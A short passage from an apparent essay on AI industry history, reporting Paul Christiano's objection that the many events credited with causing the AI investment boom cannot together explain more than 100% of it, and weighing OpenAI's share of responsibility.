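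Christiano also objected more generally to estimates of this kind. People credit the AI boom to OpenAI's founding, the release of GPT-3, Microsoft's investment, Google's decision not to scale up sooner and many other events, and they often give each one enough weight to explain most of the boom. He pointed out that all the causes together can explain only 100% of the variation in investment. He has a personal interest in small estimates, since he helped develop the method used to train ChatGPT, but his objection is sound and counts against treating the GPT-3 paper as decisive. OpenAI was also behind several of the other causes, so its total responsibility could be large even if the paper's share was small.
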